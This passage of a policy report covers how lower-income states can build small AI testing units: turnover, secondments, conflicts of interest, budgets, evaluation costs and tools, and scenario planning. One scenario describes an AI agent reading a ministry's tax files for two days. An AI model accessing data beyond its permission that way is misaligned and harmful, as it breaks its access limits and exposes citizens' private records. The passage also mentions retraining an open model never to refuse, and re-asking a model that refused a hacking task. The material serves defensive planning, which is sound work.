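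Hosts and fellows were often unsure which of these two jobs the fellow was there to do, and some fellows arrived to find no work ready for them. In 12 countries, at least half of the fellows surveyed said that poor line management had seriously limited their work. This evidence is mostly participants' opinions, and the evaluators could not compare the ministries with similar ones that had no fellow. But fellows and supervisors had little reason to invent complaints about management. An AI unit could easily have the same problem, because a visiting engineer whose manager cannot tell a good test from a bad one will end up choosing the work alone.

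### How many trained people stay

Turnover decides how much any of these schemes leaves behind. Suppose a unit gains s trained people each year and loses a share q of its staff. If it starts the year with N people, it ends with

N − qN + s

The number stops changing when departures equal arrivals, that is, when qN = s. The unit therefore settles at

N = s/q

A team that gains three people a year and loses 30% of its staff annually levels off at ten people. If it started with no staff, it would have about eight people after five years. After ten years, its donor could truthfully report having trained 30 people, but only about ten would still be there.

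Better pay elsewhere raises q, the share of staff who leave each year. If 10% of staff leave each year for family or other reasons, and another 40% get a better-paid offer that half of them accept, q is 10% + 40% × ½ = 30%. If foreign companies raise their offers until three-quarters accept, q rises to 40% and the unit shrinks from ten people to between seven and eight. It would need four recruits a year instead of three to get back to ten. Good training can make this worse, because well-trained staff are the ones who get the offers.

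Either doubling recruitment to six a year or halving departures to 15% would bring the original unit to 20 people. Halving departures would produce a much more experienced unit. About 72% of its staff would have been there for at least two years, compared with 49% if recruitment doubled, and it would need only half as many training places.

Keeping people also costs money, of course. If training one person costs T, a pay rise of r per person per year saves money when

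r < T × (the fall in q)

If a placement abroad costs $60,000 and a pay rise cuts departures from 30% to 15%, the rise pays for itself as long as it is below $9,000. A rise of that size might be enough to keep an engineer from joining a local bank, but it would hardly matter to someone with an offer from San Francisco, so it might not reduce departures.

AI skills complicate the comparison because people can stay and still fall behind. If a fifth of those who stay lose touch with current methods each year, a unit with three arrivals and 30% departures a year has only about seven up-to-date testers. Halving departures raises that to about nine rather than doubling it. A unit that keeps its people must therefore keep training them, and a short placement every year or two may serve it better than one long one. The model also leaves out chance. If a company hires three people at once from a unit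 of ten, the unit loses the equivalent of a year's recruitment.

### How the UK institute recruits

Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) with drawing top technical talent into government despite lower salaries. Its recent advertisement for a director offers between £100,000 and £162,500 a year, far less than a leading developer would pay for comparable experience.

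The institute recruited specialists partly by hiring them quickly. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how, in 2024, the institute approached the commission, which regulates hiring into the British civil service. The people the institute wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying. British law requires open competition for government jobs but allows exceptions. The commission let the institute hire a small number of specialists without open competition, provided that the roles fitted agreed limits and the candidates passed technical and behavioural interviews. It monitored the results and raised the limit as the institute showed it could be trusted. The commission also publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts.

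A lower-income state could copy this procedure at almost no cost, but it would have to copy the supervision too. Otherwise, ministers who give jobs to allies would use the exception to open competition to do so. Fast hiring cannot replace the British institute's other attractions, above all the chance to test models that nobody outside the developer has seen.

The UK's AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, so it could recruit the experts that states outside the leading AI nations most need. A job there is an excellent opportunity for a Kenyan engineer, but it makes Kenya's institute more likely to lose that engineer for good unless the job includes an arrangement to return.

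### Exchanges between AI institutes

The clearest commitments to exchange staff are between rich countries. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to explore personnel exchanges, and a British partnership with Canada the following month provided for secondments. These agreements permit placements but don't show how many people went or what they learned.

Lower-income states have had foreign help with AI in other forms. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that Britain often helped other countries set up their institutes, which could mean anything from sharing a manual to lending an engineer. In Rwanda, Germany's development agency, GIZ, helped the technology ministry and the telecom and utilities regulator draft the national AI policy that the cabinet approved in 2023. The Rwandan case is useful because a telecom regulator took on AI with outside experts, but people can help write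 an excellent policy without learning how to test a model.

A joint testing exercise would be a good occasion for a real placement. Kenya could send two engineers to Singapore to run the Kiswahili tasks, instead of writing the tasks for Singapore to run. The engineers would have real work on arrival, which many ODI fellows lacked, and a reason to use the same software at home. Singapore would have to spend time supervising them, and Kenya would have to promise them computing power when they got back. Otherwise they would be like the African regulators who returned from Ghana to agencies without proper guidelines.

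### Clearance, secrecy and skills that date

Security vetting could keep a seconded official from the most sensitive work. The British institute's requirements vary by role, and some roles need no vetting. For those that do, the checks normally require several years of residence in Britain, typically three for the basic counter-terrorism check and five for regular access to secret material. An official who arrives from Zambia for six months would not meet either requirement. The host could waive the residence requirement more easily for a close ally than for a country with which it shares no intelligence.

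Agreements with developers can also keep seconded officials out of model tests. A company that gives an institute early access to a model will usually limit who may see it, and may refuse to include a foreign official who will soon return home. American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even within the United States. After the American government's intervention in September 2026, the British institute has good reason to be careful about whom it includes in such tests.

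AI testers can train on real material more easily than medicines assessors can. The Swiss trainers would have had to invent files for practice, but a visiting engineer can practise every step of a test on an open-weight model. The engineer would miss negotiations with developers and tests of unreleased models, which a lower-income state is unlikely to carry out soon. A secondment built around open-weight models could therefore teach most of the skills with few confidentiality problems.

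The speed of AI progress is a harder problem. At the pace the UK institute has measured, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete will grow more than fivefold during a year-long placement. An engineer who spends that year mastering one set of tests may return home to find them outdated. The host should have visitors work on several evaluations, so that they learn how to replace a test as well as how to run it. Visitors should also keep some access to their former colleagues after they leave. Käser and colleagues found that 12 of the 21 fellows they surveyed valued contacts from the placement as a source of later collaboration, and messaging a former colleague in London may be the fastest way for a small unit to learn that its test has stopped working.

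### When the expert has another employer

An expert on loan to government from an AI developer knows how such models are built, but their employer would benefit from a favourable report. In a similar case in 2013, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised the four largest accountancy firms for lending staff to the Treasury to help write tax laws and then advising clients on how to get round them. The firms replied that their staff had given technical advice and left policy to ministers. Both accounts can be true, because a technical adviser learns where the gaps in a law are even if they did not create them.

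An engineer on loan from an AI company to a testing unit would learn which dangers the unit checks for and which it misses. The engineer might also design tests that suit the employer's models, perhaps without meaning to, because people tend to measure what their own team has worked on. Many AI employees also own shares in their company, so a single bad finding could cost them more than a year of government salary.

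Foreign governments also have commercial interests. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of American AI systems. The same department houses America's testing centre, so an adviser from the centre could find a serious flaw in a product that the department is promoting. China offers AI training to officials from developing countries while its companies compete for the same customers. Even a non-profit can have commercial ties. The Tony Blair Institute, which places advisers in governments in Africa and elsewhere, has received very large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, a founder of the software company Oracle. In 2025 Lighthouse Reports published claims by former staff that the institute had promoted Oracle's products to governments. The institute denied this.

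The usual defence of borrowing staff from industry is that nobody else knows enough, and it has some force. The same parliamentary committee found that the four accountancy firms had about four times as many specialists as the tax authority in transfer pricing, the prices that branches of a multinational charge each other. Frontier AI expertise is at least as concentrated in industry. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology adviser, worked at OpenAI before she joined, and an institute that refused to hire anyone with such experience would be much weaker. But she left her old job to join, whereas someone on loan expects to go back and has to consider how their employer will react.

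The defence is also weaker for a lower-income state than for Britain. Developers' staff have special knowledge of how a company trained a model and how its filters work, but not of mobile-money fraud in Nairobi or how Amharic speakers describe chest pain. For general testing skills, the state can turn to universities, foreign institutes and non-profit evaluators. When it needs information that only the developer has, it can invite an engineer to an afternoon briefing instead of arranging a secondment.

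### Disclosure, recusal and waiting periods

**Disclosure** is the easiest safeguard to put in place. Before a placement starts, the expert lists current and recent employers, shares and any promise of a job afterwards, and the unit publishes the main points beside any report the expert worked on. Readers can then discount the findings, but they won't know by how much. Disclosure also doesn't stop the expert from taking knowledge back to their employer.

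Recusal goes further, by keeping experts away from decisions that affect their employers. American law makes it a crime for federal officials to take part in a matter that affects their own finances or their employer's, and the rule covers many people on loan from outside government. Recusal works best in an industry with many firms. Britain's Takeover Panel, which polices bids for companies, has long borrowed staff from banks and law firms. These firms are numerous enough that a secondee can work on plenty of bids that don't involve their own. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers. A secondee from one of them should not test that developer's models and should hardly test its rivals' either, so there is very little testing left for them to do.

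Waiting periods apply after the placement ends. Under Britain's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, updated in October 2025, senior civil servants who plan to take an outside job within two years of leaving may need approval or face conditions. Pat McFadden, the minister who reformed the system that year, complained that it was slow and "puts people off government roles", according to Civil Service World's *Revolving-doors shakeup*. In November 2026 the Civil Service Commission published a review that recommended ways to modernise the rules.

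If AI kept improving at the same pace, models would complete tasks about 28 times as long after a two-year wait, so most of what an official knew about the unit's tests would be worthless to a new employer. But much of the official's own skill would also be out of date, and few engineers would accept a job on those terms. A wait of about six months might protect the next round of tests without ending anyone's career. A poor state would still struggle to pay people not to work during the wait, or to enforce the rule against someone who had moved to California.

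A government could get more commitments through a contract with the organisation that lends or trains the expert. A foreign institute that takes two Kenyan engineers for six months could promise not to hire them for two years afterwards. A developer that lends an engineer could agree that the engineer will teach and advise but not score the developer's models or sign the report, and that the unit may end the placement at any time. The American scheme for lending outside experts to federal agencies, under a 1970 law, is stricter, accepting staff from universities, other governments and certain non-profits but not from for-profit companies.

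## What a small national unit must do itself, and what each route adds

Foreign reports, regional assessments and borrowed engineers help only if someone in the country can use them. A government must do five tasks itself, however much outside help it gets, and a unit of about eight people could handle them.

### Five tasks that stay at home

The unit has to know where the country uses AI models. For each system in a ministry, hospital, bank or utility, it would record the supplier, the model and version, the languages, the files and tools the model can reach, and the person who can switch it off. No foreign institute has this list, and a ministry may not have it either, because software that officials bought for another purpose can contain a model. One analyst could start with procurement records and a short questionnaire. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June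 2026, a country with such a list could have identified the same day which of its services would stop.

The unit must also read foreign reports critically and check whether the conditions for relying on them hold for the system actually in use. Dias's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* gives an example. A widely used bias test covers age, race, religion and several other traits, but not caste, so an Indian ministry that looked only at the score would miss a common form of discrimination.

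Local testing takes more than translation. Before running their first experiment, the evaluators who adapted that bias test for India checked and rewrote the question templates, had people judge whether each one was relevant, translated them into seven languages, checked the translations and devised new metrics. Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian civil-society group, worked with social workers, journalists and members of affected communities to produce about 1,000 prompts on hate speech and sex crimes for Hindi speakers.

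The unit must be able to receive incident reports. A nurse who sees a chatbot recommend a dangerous dose needs a number to call and someone who answers in the nurse's language. This takes a telephone line, a one-page form, a duty rota and a named contact at each large developer. A developer may still report late, as OpenAI did after the Medicare breach, but it could not claim that it had nobody to call.

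Finally, the unit has to advise the people who can act on its findings, whether through a contract, a bank inspection or a public warning. A health minister can do little with a failure rate, so the unit should recommend a specific action, such as switching off the chatbot's advice on doses until the supplier fixes it, while patients keep booking appointments.

### What Partnership on AI proposes

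Dias wrote the report in February 2026 for Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose policy committee includes people from Microsoft, Apple and IBM. The report sets out five strategies for "assurance" in developing economies, meaning assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy and communicating the result. Dias recommends that governments decide what to assess, choose suitable methods, build skills and infrastructure, set rules or standards, and cooperate internationally.

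The evidence consists of desk research, consultations and interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa. It is good evidence about obstacles. For example, the Kenyan research organisation AICE Africa could not simply anonymise the data it needed for safety tests because of data protection laws, so it had to use much more expensive techniques. One interviewee observed that the companies that carry out assurance in developing countries are mainly those with international clients, because of rules such as the EU's.

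The advice is mostly untested. Dias's examples show that organisations have held workshops, written guides and run pilots, but not that any government made better decisions afterwards. Dias recommends starting with a national AI risk assessment, and the main example is an American pilot programme that had tested seven applications. A unit of eight could easily spend its first year on such an assessment. The unit would probably do better to draw up a rough list of risks in a month and correct it as incidents and test results come in.

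Dias also suggests that countries unable to test systems properly can start by checking the supplier's internal procedures, which is cheaper. But suppliers may simply learn to produce good paperwork, and Dias offers no evidence that firms with better procedures sell safer systems. Another proposal is free online courses, which have helped many people into skilled work, but it is unknown whether they can produce a competent evaluator.

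The advice to test whole systems has better support. In 2025 a Singaporean pilot paired 16 testing specialists with 17 organisations that were deploying AI. They found that the right test depended heavily on how the AI was used, since a customer service chatbot can make errors that would be unacceptable in a clinic.

### An annual budget

The illustrative unit below has a head, two test engineers, a security engineer, two people who design local tests, an analyst for the register and foreign reports, and a lawyer who also deals with ministries and developers. The pay figures are assumed full costs to the employer, not survey data, and a government should replace them with its own pay scales.

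| Item | Basis | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Assumed | $48,000 |
| Three engineers | $36,000 each, assumed | $108,000 |
| Four other staff | $24,000 each, assumed | $96,000 |
| Closed-model access | 24 small evaluations, 50 long agent runs, pilots and mistakes | $15,000 |
| Rented processors | One month in total at the top price, a small processor all year | $70,000 |
| Outside reviewers and clinicians | 24 small evaluations at about $2,180 | $52,000 |
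| Training, travel and placements | Assumed | $40,000 |
| Office, backup power, internet and secure storage | Assumed | $50,000 |
| Reserve | 10% of the above | $48,000 |
| **Total** | | **$527,000** |

Almost half of the money goes to staff. If the unit had to double its engineers' pay to keep them, the total would rise by about $119,000, including the reserve. That might still cost less than repeatedly training replacements.

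Processors are the easiest item to overspend on. According to Dias, renting them from Google Cloud costs between $500 and $64,000 a month. At the top price, a full year would cost $768,000, more than everything else in the budget combined. The unit should therefore rent large machines for only a few days at a time. Dias estimates that testing a medium or large model takes four to eight processors with 40 to 80 gigabytes of memory each. This is only a rough guide because it refers to MLPerf, which measures hardware speed.

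The total of half a million dollars is less than a hundredth of the UK institute's funding. It is also small compared with initial allocations for AI trust and safety in other developing countries, which Dias puts at roughly $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil. But a poor state with a few million people might struggle to justify it, and a fall in its currency would raise the cost of every service priced in dollars.

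### One small evaluation

Suppose the health ministry wants to know how often a clinic chatbot gives dangerous advice in a local language. The unit writes 300 questions and asks each one three times. Asking a question once typically uses 1,500 tokens of input, including the chatbot's standing instructions, and 1,000 tokens of output.

The model in this example is Claude Opus 5.5, which costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. The model also gives each answer a provisional score, using 3,000 input and 500 output tokens. Two native speakers then score every answer, spending three minutes on each, and a clinician settles their disagreements. The hourly rates and the 15% disagreement rate are assumptions.

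| Step | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking 300 questions | 100 hours at $10 | $1,000 |
| Running the chatbot | 900 answers; 1.35 million input tokens, 0.9 million output | $23 |
| Automated scoring | 2.7 million input tokens, 0.45 million output | $20 |
| Two human scorers | 90 hours at $10 | $900 |
| Clinician | 135 answers, about 11 hours at $25 | $281 |
| **Total** | About 201 hours of human work | **$2,224** |

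People cost about 50 times as much as the model, and choosing a different model would hardly change this. At OpenAI's listed prices, the 900 answers would cost about $59 from GPT-6 Astra (*Pricing*) and about $12 from GPT-6 Sol. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that speakers of languages with little training data pay more for the same useful output. But even if the local language took three times as many tokens, the whole model bill would be only about $130.

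Automated scoring proved unreliable in Kiswahili in the agentic joint exercise, so the unit needs human scorers to read everything until it has checked an automated scorer in its own language.

The margin of error depends on how many independent answers the test really contains. Three answers to one question tend to resemble each other, so 900 answers tell the unit less than 900 different questions would. With n questions, k repetitions and a correlation ρ between answers to the same question, the effective number of answers is

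N = n × k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

and the 95% margin of error around a failure rate p is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ N)

If ρ is 0.5, the 900 answers give as much information as 450 independent ones. If 10% of them are dangerous, the margin is 2.8 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between about 7% and 13%. A ministry that had set a limit of 5% beforehand could confidently reject the chatbot. Asking each question once would have given a margin of 3.4 points. Writing 900 different questions would have reduced the margin to 2.0 points but cost another $2,000.

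The margin is much wider for any one topic. If only 30 of the questions concern pregnancy and the failure rate is again 10%, the margin for that topic is almost nine points. The formula accounts only for chance, so it cannot correct for questions that real patients would never ask, or for two scorers who share the same mistaken belief about a medicine.

### What the free tools provide

The unit can run such a test with existing software, like AISI's *Inspect*, instead of writing its own. An Inspect evaluation has three parts. The dataset is a table of questions with correct answers or marking guidance. The solver sends each question to the model, with extra instructions or tools if the test needs them. The scorer checks the model's response against the correct answer or guidance by matching text, using another model to judge it, or applying a rule the unit has written.

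Inspect keeps a log of every run, so a second reviewer can see what the model wrote. An engineer can run the same test on a closed model or a downloaded one by changing the model's name. For testing agents, Inspect provides sealed environments, rules for approving actions before the agent takes them, and a mode in which a person attempts the same task for comparison. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made tests.

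Running many tests safely takes more than this. The AI Security Institute's engineering playbook, released in June 2026, is a guide to the rest and divides the work into five layers. "Evaluate" is the testing framework, and "isolate" covers ways to contain a model according to the danger. "Connect" manages and records calls to model suppliers and keeps costs under control. "Run" is the researcher's workspace, and "scale" covers the computing needed for the largest open-weight models. A unit of eight would need the first three almost immediately but could rent most of the last.

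These tools save a lot of work. AISI reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, gave up its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, because some features would have taken months to build. But the tools don't include questions in Hausa, reviewers, processors or permission to test anyone's model. Someone in the unit has to program in Python, and the software keeps changing. AISI's release of 28 October 2026 changed how Inspect reads files in sealed environments, which could break existing tests. The unit should use the same version throughout each evaluation and update between evaluations.

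Using British software leaves the unit less dependent on Britain than relying on British results, because the unit can keep and change its copy even if the institute stops developing the original. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like Inspect to become the industry standard, but say this would take sustained government support.

### Learning on open-weight models

A new engineer can practise nearly every step of an evaluation on an open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the leading ones four to seven months behind the frontier, which suggests they are strong enough to teach something useful about it, at least for hacking.

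The UK institute (AISI) ran two kinds of test on the open model GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it had fewer tests of that kind.

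The long attacks are cheap to repeat. At the developers' advertised prices, one run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten runs spoiled by common mistakes, such as a broken tool or a badly written instruction, would therefore cost about $12 on DeepSeek's model.

The skills carry over to newer models better than the scores do. AISI tested only two open models for the comparison, did little to bring out their best performance and looked only at hacking. It also warns that the result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The ranking of open models also changes fast. GLM-5.2 led in June, but Kimi K3 had overtaken it by late July, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

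Open models have few safeguards, so they are poor practice for testing strong ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and AISI just asked again. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing. To practise on stronger safeguards, the unit needs closed models, and it should get the developer's written permission before testing them. Adan and colleagues cite warnings that researchers who probe closed models may lose their accounts or face legal threats.

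Hardware is the other limit. Brookings, an American think tank, describes a survey of data scientists on the African platform Zindi in which 1% had suitable processors on site and 4% paid to use them remotely. The rest relied on ordinary laptops or free services. Sub-Saharan African countries also average 87 power cuts a year. The unit could start with small models on a rented processor. For the largest models, it could pay a hosting company, but it would then usually see only the inputs and outputs and lose much of the advantage of an open model.

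### A closed model with 30 days' notice

If an American developer announces that it will release a closed model with new hacking abilities in 30 days, a lower-income state with this unit probably can't test the model beforehand. Even after release, testing through an ordinary account may give a misleading result. For example, Anthropic diverts many questions about hacking from its current top model, described in its *Claude Fable 5.2*, to a weaker one. It offers the top model's advanced cyber abilities only to security teams that pass a verification programme.

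A foreign evaluation is by far the best evidence here, because a flaw in common software is equally dangerous everywhere. Reading one takes a day or two, but it may come late or not at all. An interruption like the 17 days that British testers lost in September 2026 would use up more than half of the notice.

The unit should therefore start before any report arrives. It can use its register to find which hospitals, banks and utilities run the most exposed software, and press them to install patches they already need. A regional network can circulate warnings and lists of patches within days, but a joint assessment would take too long. A secondment arranged now would start after the release. An engineer who has already been on one may know a former colleague in London to call, though that person may not be free to answer.

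### A health chatbot in a little-tested language

In the second case, the health ministry plans a chatbot in a language that has two million speakers and that hardly any foreign testers know. A foreign report can show whether the underlying model answers medical questions correctly in English, but it gives almost no evidence about whether the chatbot will recognise a symptom that patients describe with a local idiom.

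The small evaluation above fits this problem. Two reviewers working full time could write the questions and score the answers in about three weeks. If people in a neighbouring country speak the same language, pooling would help, mainly by giving the unit more clinicians and reviewers to choose from, though it would also halve the $2,224 cost. If they speak a different language, the two countries can still share software and a marking guide.

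A visiting evaluator could improve the design in two weeks but could not judge any of the answers without the local reviewers. The visit would be most useful before the unit's first test of this kind and much less useful by the tenth. If every partner then withdrew, the unit would still have its questions, its reviewers and enough money to buy the model access itself. The supplier could stop the testing only by closing the unit's account, so the ministry should secure a right to test in the contract.

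### A downloadable model without safeguards

In the third case, someone retrains an open-weight model never to refuse a request, then puts it online. The unit needs to know what criminals can do with this version, and has no reason to test whether it refuses dangerous requests.

Existing foreign evaluations of the original model are a good start, because removing refusals mainly changes which requests a model will carry out rather than what it can do. For Kimi K3, for example, the unit could read the joint British and American assessment that NIST published. But retraining can add or damage skills, so someone should rerun a sample of the tests on the altered version in a sealed environment.

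A regional pool is most useful for testing open-weight models. Every member can download the model and confirm that its copy matches the others, without needing any developer's agreement. The members can divide the hacking tests between them, and each country then writes its own fraud scenarios, using its own payment services and languages. Engineers who trained abroad on open-weight models will have done most of this before. The computing for ten long runs might cost between $12 and $460 at the prices AISI found.

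The unit is highly independent, and it keeps the file if a partner leaves. Acting on the result is the hard part. Nobody can recall the model, so the government can only warn banks, telephone companies and the police, and help them recognise the frauds that worked best in the tests.

### An AI agent inside a ministry

In the last case, an administrator finds that an AI agent has been reading tax files for two days. Within hours, the ministry has to cut off the agent's access, save the records of what it did, replace passwords and find out what else it reached. Only people with authority over the ministry's systems can do this.

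Foreign accounts of past incidents, such as the UK institute's report on Mythos 5, can help the team guess the agent's next move. Neighbouring countries may be able to lend security staff remotely within a day if the governments have already signed an agreement covering secrecy and who gives the orders. Those countries also need a quick warning, because the same agent may be in their systems. A foreign expert already working in the ministry is very valuable, but if that expert is on loan from the agent's developer, somebody else should lead the investigation.

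The developer may hold the best record of what the agent did, but getting it could take months. Dias notes that American privacy law bars companies from giving personal communications to foreign authorities unless the two countries have a suitable treaty or agreement, and the files the agent copied could well include such messages. A ministry that keeps its own detailed logs can contain the agent and assess the damage without the developer, even if it never learns why the agent entered its systems.

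### Comparing the routes

| Case | Route | Speed | Relevance | Cost to the state | Independence | If the partner withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New closed model | Foreign evaluation | Days, if testers have access | High, except on local exposure | Reading time | Low | No early evidence; repairs can continue |
| | Regional pool | Days for warnings, months for tests | High where members use the same software | Low | Low | Each state warns its own networks |
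| | Secondment | Too slow, unless staff are already back | Moderate | High per person | Low | Skills remain, contacts may not |
| Health chatbot | Foreign evaluation | Immediate if published | Low | Reading time | Low | Little lost |
| | Regional pool | Weeks | High for a shared language | A share of about $2,200 | Fairly high | State pays the full price |
| | Secondment | Months to arrange | High for method, low for language | Travel and pay | High if local staff score | Questions and reviewers remain |
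| Model without safeguards | Foreign evaluation | Days to weeks | High for hacking, low for local fraud | Reading time and a few repeat runs | Fairly high, as the unit can repeat tests | Unit keeps the file |
| | Regional pool | Days to weeks | High | Shared staff and computing | High | Unit tests fewer things |
| | Secondment | Immediate if staff are already back | High | High per person | High | Skills remain while staff do |
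| Agent in a ministry | Foreign evaluation | Immediate for past incidents | Moderate | Reading time | Low | Little lost |
| | Regional pool | About a day, with a prior agreement | High once helpers see the logs | Moderate | Moderate | Ministry continues with fewer people |
| | Secondment | Immediate only if the expert is in post | High | High | Depends on the expert's employer | A serious loss in mid-incident |

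No route is best in every case. Foreign evaluations are cheap and quick, but they are weakest on the health chatbot, where the unit can do the most itself. Secondment seems useful if it starts a year before an emergency but of little use once one has begun, so a government has to pay for it before the need is clear.

A state with 100,000 people cannot afford eight specialists and would have too little work for some of them. It might employ two to keep the register, read foreign reports and answer the incident line, and rely on a regional body or a larger neighbour for testing. Sending one of the two abroad for six months would halve the unit, so visits of a week or two make more sense.

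A populous lower-income state has enough ministries, banks and languages to keep the full unit busy. It should spend most of its testing time on local services and open-weight models, and leave weapons tests to foreign institutes. It can have one engineer abroad at a time. Its neighbours may come to depend on it, so it has reason to ask them early for reviewers or money.

Where countries already share a working regulator, it is the natural place to put the engineers and the computing budget, and it can negotiate with developers on behalf of all its members. The national offices can then be small. But a mistake by the shared regulator can affect every member, so at least one member should keep enough expertise to repeat a few of its tests.

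| | At home | Foreign evaluations | Regional pool | Secondment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small state | Two people for the register, reports, incidents and advice | Main source on frontier models | Main source of testing | Short visits, mostly inward |
| Populous lower-income state | Full unit, with regular tests in local languages | For weapons and advanced hacking | Shares open-model tests and may lead them | One engineer abroad at a time |
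| Region with a working common regulator | Two or three people in each state, plus native-speaking reviewers | The regulator reads and summarises them for all members | Standing test team with its own budget | National staff rotate through the regulator |
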